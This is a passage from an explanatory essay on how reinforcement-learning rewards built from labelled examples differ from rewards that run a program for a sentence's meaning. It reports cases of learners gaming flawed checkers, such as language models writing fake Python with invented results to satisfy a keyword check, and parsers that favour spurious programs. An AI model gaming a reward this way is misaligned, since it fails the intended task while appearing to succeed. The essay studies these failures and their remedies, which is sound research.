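# Rewards that check labelled examples and rewards that run a program for the meaning: how learners exploit the difference

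## Two ways to reward a learner for doing what a sentence says

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner, by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in later attempts. When the task is given as a sentence, such as an instruction to a robot or a question about a table, a designer has to turn that sentence into a rule for giving reward, and there are broadly two ways to do it. The designer can collect examples labelled with whether the sentence holds and reward the learner for agreeing with the labels. Or the designer can write a program that decides whether the sentence holds in any situation, and run it on whatever the learner produces. The two rewards often agree on every case that anyone thought to check, but they can differ on other cases, and training can push the learner into those.

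### The basic terms

A state, or world, is one complete situation in which a sentence can be true or false, such as an arrangement of blocks or the contents of a database. The intended meaning of a sentence is a function that gives the correct verdict for every possible state. The verdict is true or false for a statement and an answer for a question. A labelled example is one state paired with its correct verdict. A semantic program is code that returns a verdict for any state, so it defines a meaning across all states.

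An example reward depends only on a fixed, finite set of labelled examples. A program reward comes from running a program for the sentence's meaning on the state the learner produced, or from comparing the learner's output with the program's output over many states.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing what to do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses π(a | s) for the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and a reward function returns a number. Training changes π to raise the expected sum of these numbers, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

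Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward while failing the task its designer had in mind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. It compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with a true reward, which the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected total proxy reward but lowers the expected total true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points for the attic and the bedroom only, the proxy and true rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If it earns points for the attic alone, it earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

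### Extension and intension

Philosophers of language drew the distinction behind the two kinds of reward long ago. A description's extension is the set of cases it actually covers, and its intension is the rule that decides every case, including those that never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* uses Rudolf Carnap's example of "human" and "featherless biped", which share an extension because they apply to the same beings in the world as it is. Their intensions differ because they would apply to different beings in other possible states. Carnap treated an intension as a mathematical function on states, while an extension belongs to a single state. Lewis (1983), in *'Tensions*, applied the same treatment to whole sentences. A sentence's intension is the function from indices to truth values, where an index specifies a world, a time and whatever else the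 truth value may depend on. The "intended meaning" defined above is a function of this kind.

According to the encyclopedia, a later approach originating with the logician Moschovakis identifies the sense of an expression with an algorithm that computes its truth value. Such an algorithm is close to a semantic program, but the approach draws finer distinctions than a reward needs. Two different algorithms may compute the same function, and a learner would then receive the same reward in every state whichever one was used.

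Labelled examples are a sample of an extension. Any rule that agrees with the labels in those few states fits the examples, however it behaves in other states. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) still uses the old term "extensional" for checks that compare only the labels a rule assigns, and traces a form of reward hacking in language models to such checks.

### Stored answers and fitted judges

Example rewards take two forms in practice. In one, the learner writes a program, the trainer runs it on one or a few stored worlds, and the reward is 1 if the result matches the stored answer. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can earn this reward without doing what the question asks. In its example, the learner has to find which nation in a medal table won the most silver medals. The answer is the United States,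 with 12. The United States also won the most gold medals and has the lowest number in the rank column, so a program that looks up either of those returns the right answer and earns full reward. Agarwal and colleagues call such a reward underspecified because it does not separate purposeful from accidental success.

*Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) supplies the standard terms. A program is consistent if it returns the known answer on the given table. A consistent program is correct if it computes the answer in a valid way, and spurious if it reaches the answer by accident. A spurious program would give a wrong answer if the table changed. This is an example reward even though the learner's output is itself a semantic program, because the trainer runs that program only on stored worlds, and its behaviour on all other worlds has no effect on the reward. Unit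 tests for code have the same form, with a few stored inputs and a known result for each. They supply much of the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of training language models in which an automatic check scores the output.

The other form suits robots, which change the world in ways a camera can record instead of producing a program. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so. So the user labels images, a classifier learns to predict the labels, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability of success that the classifier assigns. *PAKT* (2026) still uses this method, with a classifier trained on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task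 and then frozen. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a half-finished insertion, because these reduce false successes during training.

Like a semantic program, a classifier of this kind returns an output for every state. But all its information about the sentence comes from the labels, and its output on unlabelled states depends on how a neural network happens to generalise.

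A program reward needs code that interprets the sentence, and that code is hard to write. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) say that writing it by hand is onerous at best and, for unrestricted natural language, would require solving language understanding. Language models have since made the code easier to write. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey systems that turn a verbal description into executable reward code, though the code still has to reflect the original intent.

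### Two blocks on a strip of five cells

A strip of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show the full difference. A red block and a blue block stand in different cells, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 states. The state (4, 2) has red in cell 4 and blue in cell 2. A move either shifts one block by one cell or hops it over the other block if there is a free cell beyond. The instruction "put red left of blue" is satisfied in ten of the 20 states.

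Someone labels three states: (1, 2) true, (3, 4) true and (4, 2) false. A verdict function can accept or reject each of the 17 unlabelled states, so 2^17 = 131,072 functions fit the labels. One of them is the intended meaning. Another 255 err only by rejecting states in which red is left of blue, since eight such states are unlabelled and 2^8 = 256. The remaining functions, 99.8 per cent of the total, accept at least one state in which red is not left of blue.

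Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of verdicts that no sensible learner would arrive at. But "red is in an odd cell" is a simple rule that fits all three labels. It is wrong in 10 of the 20 states: in six it gives a reward although red is to the right of blue, and in four it gives none although red is to the left. A learner that starts at (4, 2) can earn the reward by moving red one step right to cell 5, which leaves red on the wrong side and further from blue. Reaching the intended goal takes at least two moves, for example red to cell 3 and then over blue into cell 1. If later rewards count for less, the wrong move also earns more.

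"Red is immediately left of blue" also fits the three labels. Its only errors are that it withholds reward in the six states where red is left of blue with a gap between them. A learner that starts at (4, 2) and maximises this reward reaches (1, 2) or (4, 5) in two moves, and the instruction holds in both states.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, explain why false positives in a reward do more harm than false negatives. A false positive, a reward for a state that does not deserve it, encourages the learner to keep returning to that state. A false negative, a missing reward for a state that deserves one, is easier to tolerate as long as some other good state is still rewarded, although learning may be slower and the result less than optimal. When they added each kind of error to the reward of a robot arm learning to reach a target, the arm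 still learned with a very large share of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. Their own method gives a reward only when the camera image matches the goal image exactly, which produces many false negatives but no false positives.

Under the strict definition, even the "immediately left" reading is hackable. Suppose a cautious policy always ends in (1, 3), and an erratic one ends in (1, 2) half the time and in (4, 2) otherwise. The erratic policy scores higher on the proxy, one half to zero, but the cautious policy scores higher on the instruction, one to one half. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can avoid such a disagreement only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which a proxy is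 a reward that correlates with the true one, and hacking occurs when optimising it leaves the true reward below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. This second definition seems more useful here for asking where training ends up, because maximising "odd cell" can do harm on the strip, while maximising "immediately left" does not.

The semantic program for the instruction is one line, `red < blue`. It classifies all 20 states correctly, and it would do the same on a strip of five thousand cells. On the small strip, somebody could also label every state, and the two kinds of reward would then be the same. Real tasks have too many states for that. Singh and colleagues note that a typical robot run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states.

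### How fast examples remove wrong readings

More labels eliminate more wrong readings. If the labelled states are independent random draws, a reading that errs on a share e of all states agrees with any one label with probability 1 − e, so it passes k examples with probability (1 − e)^k. With e = 0.1 and k = 20, that probability is about 0.122, so about 122 of 1,000 such readings would pass. It takes 66 examples to bring the expected number below one.

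The table applies the formula to the strip, with three random labels. It includes one more wrong reading, which matches the intended meaning except that it also accepts the state (5, 2).

| Reading | States wrongly paid | States wrongly unpaid | e | Chance of passing 3 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is in an odd cell | 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Red is immediately left of blue | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
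| Red is left of blue, or the state is (5, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| `red < blue` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula does not account for the direction of a mistake. By this measure, the reading that also accepts (5, 2) is much better than the other two wrong readings, and 36 per cent of readings with its error rate would pass even 20 randomly chosen labels.

### When the policy chooses the states

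The survival estimate is informative about future reward only if the states that will earn it resemble the random states on which someone checked the reading. Training makes them differ, because it moves the policy towards whatever states earn reward. A learner that starts at (4, 2) is one move away from (5, 2) and two moves away from any good state. Under the reading that also accepts (5, 2), a trained policy goes there every time. The error rate, which was 5 per cent on random states, is then 100 per cent on the states the learner reaches.

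Robotics researchers know this problem from fitted judges. Singh and colleagues warn that a policy can reach states that are unlike those in the classifier's training set and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. They say that only negative examples covering the entire state space would rule this out. *SERL* (2024) describes one countermeasure, VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as a negative and updates the classifier after each round. Singh and colleagues instead have the robot ask the user, at regular intervals, to label the recent state that its classifier rates most likely to be a success. It does this 25 to 75 times in a run. Only a state classified as a success can be a false positive, so these questions target states that random sampling would rarely pick. Both methods help because they don't rely on a fixed set of examples.

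The clearest controlled evidence comes from language models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums with decimal numbers, where an exact checker exists, and corrupted the checker in known ways. Flipping a fixed share of the checker's verdicts at random delayed learning but left final performance about the same. Other errors were systematic and depended on the content of the answer. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, nearly every wrong answer was earning reward by about step 50 and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give the accuracy in that case as 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6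 per cent with an intact checker.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found total collapse under a checker that made very few false positives at the start. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained from it. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. They interpret the literature as a whole as showing that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

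Random errors do harm too. The false positives in Lin and colleagues' robot experiment were random flips, and they did considerable damage. Gupta and Joshi also cite work on code generation in which false positives did more harm than false negatives, even when both were random and the checker was equally informative overall.

There is also evidence that learners do not always exploit a flawed reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false positives in a public set of programming tasks. The original tests, about three per task, accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so these errors do not average out as random ones do. Zhang trained small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 tasks for 400 steps, once with the original tests and once with about a hundred additional tests per task in their place. On tasks held out from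 training, the main model did only 0.20 percentage points better with the larger set. Nearly half of the false positives that earned reward were real bugs, but their share did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang makes no claim about longer runs or larger models.

The two results are compatible. Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a model could exploit with one habit across every problem, whereas each of Zhang's false positives required a different wrong program for its task. Training can reinforce one general habit more easily than hundreds of unrelated wrong programs. Zhang also found that sixteen attempts per task by the untrained model, checked against both sets of tests, predicted fairly accurately which tasks would later reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80), and did so better than random sampling. An estimate based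 on the learner's own behaviour is more informative than one based on random states, at least until training changes that behaviour.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, as the model produces more of the errors the checker accepts. Average reward alone is therefore not enough to detect the problem.

### Three ways a semantic program can fail

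With a program reward, the learner has no unlabelled states to exploit. But it earns reward for whatever the code computes, which can differ from the intended meaning in three ways.

1. The program is wrong. It returns the wrong verdict in some states, because of a bug or because the programmer misread the sentence. Someone who numbers the cells from the right and still writes `red < blue` has a reward for the opposite instruction. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A milder version arises when the sentence itself is vague and the programmer has to pick a sense. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" would mean immediately above.

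2. The program is too weak. It accepts every state the sentence allows, and others besides. On the strip, `red < 5` is true in all ten good states and in six bad ones. One of the six is (4, 2), so a learner that starts there can collect its reward without moving. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found the same fault in formal specifications for code, where the condition on the output was so loose that returning a constant earned full reward.

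3. The state description leaves something out. A program can be a perfect translation of the sentence and still read a record that omits part of what matters. If the record of the strip contains only two cell numbers, no code that reads it can detect that the learner cracked the blue block on the way. Rewriting the program does not help, because somebody has to record more of the world. Skalse and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that depend on only some of the features relevant to the true reward: under suitable assumptions, optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

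## Instructions labelled only with the final state: the SCONE experiments

The wrong readings of "put red left of blue" could earn reward because nobody had labelled the states that would have shown they were wrong. The intended reading also fitted the labels and would have earned the same reward, so it is not obvious why training should favour a wrong one. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) gave an early and exact answer in *From Language to Programs*, where they trained small neural networks to translate instructions into programs. The networks are now obsolete, but the argument depends only on how rewards change probabilities, and recent work on language models uses the same mathematics.

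### A start world, five sentences and a target world

The experiments use the SCONE dataset, which Long, Pasupat and Liang introduced in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* (2016). For each example, they generated a random start world and five random actions, then paid online workers to describe each change in a sentence. The dataset has three domains, each with 4,400 to 5,000 examples. ALCHEMY has beakers of coloured chemicals, and TANGRAMS has a row of shapes. SCENE has people in coloured shirts and hats who enter, leave, trade hats and move along a stage with ten positions.

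The learner receives the start world and the sentences, and writes a program. The reward is 1 if the program produces the target world and 0 otherwise. No example includes the correct program. Guu and colleagues made the task somewhat easier by cutting each example into nine shorter ones of one or two sentences, each with the world recorded at its end as the target.

In the paper's illustration, the man in the yellow hat has to move to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program is `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`. But the man is also wearing a red shirt, and the place to the woman's left is position 1, so `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` produces the same target world and gets the same reward. A learner trained on this second program learns that "man in the yellow hat" means a person in a red shirt. When the man in the yellow hat wears a green shirt, the learner will move somebody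 else or nobody.

Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that reach the target world, and almost all of them are spurious. There are so many because a program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and can specify a destination in several ways. These choices multiply over a series of actions. If each of five actions could be written in five equivalent ways, there would be 5^5 = 3,125 programs.

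### How an update divides among rewarded programs

Let x stand for the start world and the sentences, z for a program, and p(z | x) for the probability that the network writes z. R(z) is the reward, 1 or 0. The expected reward on one example is

G = Σ R(z) p(z | x),

summed over all programs, which is simply the total probability of the rewarded ones. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of G over the examples. Researchers who translate sentences into programs had traditionally used another method, maximum marginal likelihood. It treats the program as a hidden step between the sentences and the target world, and maximises the probability of the target. For a single example, that probability is also G. The methods differ only in how they combine examples, since maximum marginal likelihood multiplies the values of G instead of adding them.

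Neither objective depends on how G is split among the rewarded programs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, under any right-or-wrong reward, a policy that puts all its probability on one accepted output scores the same as one that spreads it over all of them. Neither objective therefore favours the correct program over the other rewarded ones. The split depends on where training starts and on the steps it takes.

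Each step follows the gradient, the direction of change in the network that raises the objective fastest. For both methods, the gradient on one example has the form

Σ q(z) R(z) ∇ log p(z | x).

The factor ∇ log p(z | x) is the change that makes program z more probable, and q(z) is the weight on that change. In reinforcement learning, q(z) is the program's current probability, p(z | x), while in maximum marginal likelihood it is p(z | x) / G, the program's share of the total probability of all rewarded programs.

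Suppose only two programs earn the reward, a spurious one with probability 0.1 and the correct one with probability 0.001. Reinforcement learning gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.001. Maximum marginal likelihood divides both by 0.101, which gives 0.99 and 0.01. In either case, about 99 per cent of the update goes to the spurious program. Guu and colleagues point out that the correct program may never catch up. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it also makes the steps towards the spurious program larger.

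Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for what happens next when a policy has separate parameters for each example. If two rewarded outputs have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at a rate proportional to (p₁ − p₂)(1 − G). The ratio therefore keeps moving in favour of the more probable output, and the change slows only as G approaches 1. If a policy starts with probability 0.1 on the spurious program, 0.001 on the correct one and 0.899 on failure, then by the time 99 per cent of attempts earn reward, the ratio of spurious to correct has risen from 100:1 to about 2,900:1, and the probability of the correct program has fallen to about 0.0003.

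Many people who train language models add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Li and colleagues, the ideal solution under that penalty keeps the odds between equally rewarded outputs the same as in the starting model. In this example the odds would stay at 100 to 1, so the penalty would keep the imbalance from growing but would not correct it.

### Why short programs get a head start

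The hundredfold advantage in this example is realistic and comes from program length. The network generates a program one token at a time, and the program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The spurious program for the yellow-hat instruction has four tokens (`red`, `hasShirt`, `1`, `move`) and the correct one has six. If an untrained network chose among ten equally likely options at each step, the spurious program would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the correct one 1 in 1,000,000.

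Search makes this worse. SCENE has more than 10^15 well-formed programs, too many to sum over, so each update uses only the programs that a search finds. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, samples programs from the current policy. Beam search, the usual choice with maximum marginal likelihood, builds programs token by token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. Both methods mainly find programs that are already probable under the policy. If the search misses the correct program, the update gives that program no weight and it remains improbable, while any spurious programs the search found become easier to find again.

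*Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2021) reports the same effect with an even weaker reward, which a program earned just by running and returning a non-empty result. Training the model to favour programs that the search had already found reduced exploration and strengthened the model's preference for short programs.

### What the network learned

In one training example, the instruction is for a man in a purple shirt and red hat to move to just right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. After training with beam search and maximum marginal likelihood, the network gave a probability of 0.887 to `move(index(allPeople, 2), 2)`, which moves the second person to position 2. This program reaches the target world in that example, but it uses none of the description in the instruction. The other top-ranked programs also moved the second person, but to various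 wrong positions.

On this example, the network had a higher expected reward than the one Guu and colleagues trained with their own method, so anyone choosing between the two by training reward here would have picked the wrong one. The network trained with their method spread its probability over several rewarded programs, including correct ones, and gave none of them more than 0.122.

At test time, the beam-search network referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat colour. Position is an especially unlikely meaning in SCENE, because Long and colleagues removed every visual sign of absolute position from the pictures they showed the workers who wrote the sentences. They did this so that the workers would write "to the left of the man in the red hat" instead of "to position 2".

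### Searching more widely and weighting more evenly

Guu and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, randomised beam search, fills the beam with partial programs one at a time, picking a random candidate with a small probability ε and otherwise the most probable one left. This keeps some unlikely programs in the beam. Beam search also has an advantage over sampling when one program has nearly all the probability, because sampling then returns that program again and again, while a beam of 32 still has room for 31 others.

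Randomising the beam search improved accuracy on SCENE, but enlarging the beam did not. Accuracy here is the share of test examples in which the program produces the correct final world. With maximum marginal likelihood, the median accuracy on five instructions was 20.1 per cent with an ordinary beam of 32 and 13.9 per cent with one of 128. A randomised beam of 32 with ε = 0.15 reached 33.5 per cent.

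The second repair changes the weights by raising each program's share of the rewarded probability to a power β and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary maximum marginal likelihood, while β = 0 gives the same weight to every rewarded program that the search finds. The table shows how β affects the two-program example above and lists the median accuracies that Guu and colleagues measured on five instructions with a randomised beam.

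| Weighting | Share of update to the spurious program | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 99% | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 76% | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 50% | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weighting (β = 0) helped a lot in SCENE but hurt in TANGRAMS, and no single value of β was best everywhere. Guu and colleagues suggest that a low β is useful early in training, when the policy's probabilities mean little, and becomes harmful once they are informative. In ALCHEMY, β = 0 reached good accuracy in half the training time of β = 1, but their final accuracies were similar.

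The gap between the first two rows comes instead from how the methods weight examples. Maximum marginal likelihood gives every example a total weight of 1, however rarely the network solves it, whereas reinforcement learning gives almost no weight to examples the network almost never solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this imbalance for current language models and shows that expected reward is only a first-order approximation to the likelihood objective. The correction shifts weight between problems, but among the accepted answers to one problem, the more probable ones still receive more weight.

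*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the idea behind a low β. It adds a bonus to the reward for accepted outputs, and the bonus is larger for those the starting model rarely produced. A rare spurious answer would get the same bonus as an equally rare correct one.

In the main comparison, the combined method reached 46.2 per cent on five instructions in SCENE, against 33.9 for REINFORCE and 32.5 for ordinary beam search. In TANGRAMS, the combined method and REINFORCE scored about the same, at 37.1 and 37.3. That fits the explanation, because a TANGRAMS program can refer to a shape only by its index or its role in an earlier action, so there are fewer wrong ways to pick out the right object.

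The SCENE comparison overstates what the two repairs achieved, however, because the combined method also gave the network a record of the objects its partly written program had picked out so far, instead of the program's last few tokens. With ordinary β = 1 weights and a randomised beam, that change alone raised the median in SCENE from 33.5 to 43.1. In ALCHEMY and TANGRAMS, the best version of the combined method used β = 1, so it left out the second repair.

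The figures in the main comparison also come from each method's best run on validation data. For ordinary beam search in SCENE, the best run scored 32.5, but the median of five runs with the same beam size was the 13.9 given above. One would expect such a large spread if the outcome depends on which programs the search happens to find first.

In *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried the same weightings on sequences of questions about tables and got the opposite result to the one on SCENE. Equal weighting scored 31.3 per cent on the test set, while putting all the weight on the highest-ranked rewarded program scored 41.6. They argue that putting all the weight on one program works well when the search is good enough for that program to be the correct one, and that spreading the weight is safer when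 it isn't.

Misra and colleagues also object that random noise does not specifically steer the search towards the correct program. They instead guided it with simple hints about language. The search favoured programs that shared words with the question, and programs that matched a list of 40 word pairs, such as "most" with the operator `Max`. In 100 training examples, the number whose top program was spurious fell from 53 to 23. The hints required no new labels, but they added information about what words mean, which the reward had not contained.

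### When other examples correct the error

The argument so far has treated each example separately, but a network shares its parameters across all of them. Guu and colleagues note in passing that this sharing should help the network learn the correct programs. If many sentences mention a yellow hat, `hasHat(yellow)` will be part of a correct program for each, while the spurious programs will vary between examples. The updates towards the correct reading therefore add up, and the others may cancel out.

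Li and colleagues tested a modern version of this idea. They trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer for each. They varied only how much the accepted wrong answers overlapped between problems. Before training, about 13 per cent of the rewarded probability was on wrong answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent, because the checker rejected that answer on the other 63 problems, which pushed its probability down. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 per cent after training. When each problem had separate parameters, the overlap made no difference.

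The second result is less secure than the first. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended between 2 and 56 per cent, with a median slightly below the starting level. Whether training raised or lowered the share of wrong answers also depended on the learning rate. The effect of overlap was more stable and appeared at every learning rate at which training converged.

This may explain why the beam-search network learned to refer to people by position and not by a jumble of wrong colours. Reading "yellow hat" as a red shirt works only where the two happen to coincide, so other sentences about yellow hats discourage it. Referring to people by position works in every SCENE example, provided that the number is right. That single habit earns reward across the whole training set, like the habits that Egashira and colleagues' models learned from a systematically faulty checker.

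### A learned reward and a reward for consistency

Two later methods deliberately use the comparison between examples. Agarwal and colleagues developed one of them, Meta Reward Learning. It adds an auxiliary reward, given only to successful programs, that ranks programs the original reward treats as equal. The auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of simple features, such as the program's length and how many of the question's names and numbers it uses. An outer loop takes one training step with the current auxiliary reward, checks how well the updated policy does on held-out questions, and adjusts the weights to improve that result. The idea is that a policy trained on accidental successes will do worse on new questions.

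The first test of Meta Reward Learning used a maze with deadly traps, where a blind agent had to follow written directions. Every version of the agent solved nearly all the training mazes. An agent trained only on the correct routes reached the goal in 92.6 per cent of new mazes. When the training data also contained routes that reached the goal without following the directions, the figure fell to 69.8 per cent. Meta Reward Learning raised it to 74.5 per cent, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

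On two sets of real questions about tables, the full method improved accuracy by 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points over the earlier system it built on. Part of the gain came from a wider search, and the learned reward added 0.8 and 0.6 points. One question was which tree is the most dense in India. The earlier system's program found the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to be Indian, while the new system's program first selected the Indian trees and then found the densest of them.

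The learned reward favoured shorter programs and programs that used more of the names and numbers in the question. Favouring short programs may suit questions about tables, but in SCONE short spurious programs were a large part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues say that distinguishing purposeful from accidental success without human supervision remains an open problem.

*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) rewards a program for representing a phrase the same way as programs for other sentences do. "There is a yellow object above a black object" shares most of its words with "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object", so the two programs should have a part in common. The method finds the pieces of a program that belong to the shared phrase by using the network's attention weights, which indicate the words it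 relied on to write each piece. It then measures how much those pieces overlap with the corresponding pieces of the other sentence's candidate programs, and adds this score to the usual reward. The score includes only candidates that give the right verdicts, and gives more weight to the more probable ones.

The data Gupta and colleagues used already gave some protection against accidental success, because each sentence came with four images and a program had to give the correct true-or-false verdict on all four. A change to the programming language raised the share of sentences with four correct verdicts on the public test set from 61.3 to 69.6 per cent, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 71.0. The old language had shortcuts that forced the same phrase into different code in different sentences, so even correct programs would have looked inconsistent. The method also relied on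 about ten groups of equivalent phrases that the researchers had picked by hand.

### Readings that the labels do not separate

All these methods rely on the same limited evidence. Suppose that in every SCONE example, including the held-out ones, the people in yellow hats were exactly the people in red shirts. `hasHat(yellow)` and `hasShirt(red)` would always select the same people. A wider search would find both programs, and equal weighting would not favor either. A consistency reward would give full reward to either reading as long as the network used it every time. Held-out accuracy would also be the same for both.

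A hint that matches the word "yellow" to the token `yellow` would choose correctly, because a person decided in advance that programs should reuse the words of the sentence. The hint can mislead when the wording and the program differ. For the medal-table question, a program that sorts by the silver column matches the word "silver". But if a question asked for the most successful nation, matching words would not determine which column to use.

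*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a general version of this limit. If a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and nothing else is known about which accepted answers are wrong, then the training record, including every output, reward and gradient, is the same whichever ones are wrong. No monitor can therefore detect the errors from that record. No adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of making correct answers rarer, because an update that helps under one assignment of right and wrong does harm if the two are swapped.

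The proof allows any assignment, but language is more regular. People generally use "yellow hat" for yellow hats, so assuming that phrases keep their meaning will often favour the correct program, as the gains from the consistency reward suggest. A guarantee requires more information about correctness. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an auditor provides it by labelling some of the accepted answers as right or wrong. In SCONE, another labelled world would be enough if it put the yellow hat and the red shirt on different people. Later work on table questions and database agents adds worlds for that purpose.

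## Questions about tables: invented worlds that expose wrong readings

Pasupat and Liang built a method that rules out wrong readings of questions about tables by adding labelled worlds. They collect every program that returns the right answer on the real table, then change the table's contents. People supply the right answers for the changed tables, and the method checks which programs still answer correctly. Researchers still use the method, now on programs that language models write.

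### Several programs that return Thailand

The running example is the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", asked about an athlete's results. The three-row version below comes from the slides for Pasupat and Liang's conference talk and is shown next to an invented table. Each entry gives the venue, the position and the time.

| Year | Real table | Invented table |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Finland, 1st, 47.12 | Thailand, 1st, 53.13 |
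| 2005 | Germany, 5th, 46.62 | Finland, 1st, 47.12 |
| 2007 | Thailand, 1st, 53.13 | Germany, 5th, 46.62 |

The correct program is `R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)`. It takes the rows with position 1st, picks the one furthest down the table and returns its venue. One spurious program has `Time` in place of `Index`, so it picks the first-place row with the longest time. Another, `R[Venue].R[Next].Year.avg(R[Year].Type.Row)`, averages all the years to get 2005, finds the row for that year and returns the venue in the row after it. All three return Thailand on the real table. On the invented table, the correct program returns Finland, which is the answer anyone would give after reading the question and the table, while the spurious programs return Thailand and Germany.

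Real questions have far more candidates than this. The WikiTableQuestions dataset has 14,152 training questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia tables. Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 programs per training question that return the right answer.

They could list so many programs because they did not use the kind of search that caused trouble in SCONE. Many fragments of a program select the same thing on a given table. In the three-row table, `Venue.Germany` and `Position.5th` both select the second row, so swapping one for the other in a larger program does not change the result. A first pass therefore groups fragments by type, size and result, keeps one fragment per group, and works out which combinations of groups lead to the right answer. Only about 2,000 of some 153,000 groups lead to it. A second pass writes out all the programs that those groups can form.

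This procedure finds every fitting program, up to a fixed size, that the rules of the language allow. It found a program matching a correct, hand-written one for 76 per cent of 300 test questions, while a beam search guided by a trained model did so for 53.7 per cent.

### Inventing tables and grouping programs

Pasupat and Liang invent a table by filling each column with cells drawn from the same column of the real table. If the original cells are all different, each is used once; otherwise, values can repeat. To keep the question meaningful, sorted columns stay sorted, and anything the question mentions, such as "1st", must remain somewhere in the table.

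Drawing the columns separately breaks up the most common kind of coincidence that lets a wrong program give the right answer. For example, the longest-time program works on the real table only because the last first-place finish also had the longest time.

Next, the method runs every candidate program on 30 invented tables. It groups programs that give the same answers on all 30 into one equivalence class and treats them as a single reading. Some programs in a class are the same calculation written differently, while others agree only because of how the tables are made. For example, picking the first place listed with the latest year gives the same answer as picking the place furthest down the table, as long as the years stay in order.

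The 25,000 programs fall into an average of 1,237 classes. The correct class is often large, averaging about 3,000 programs, because an expressive language has many ways to compute the same thing.

### Choosing which tables to label

The 30 tables are easy to make, but a person has to supply the right answer for each. Pasupat and Liang so ask for labels on only five, choosing those that should reveal the most about which class is correct.

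They measure this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. If N classes are equally likely to be correct, the uncertainty is log₂ N. Suppose that people label a chosen set of tables and that t is the list of answers they give. The classes that would have produced exactly those answers form a group F_t, and the uncertainty left is log₂ |F_t|, where |F_t| is the number of classes in the group. Before anyone labels the tables, the probability of getting the answers t is |F_t| / N. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore

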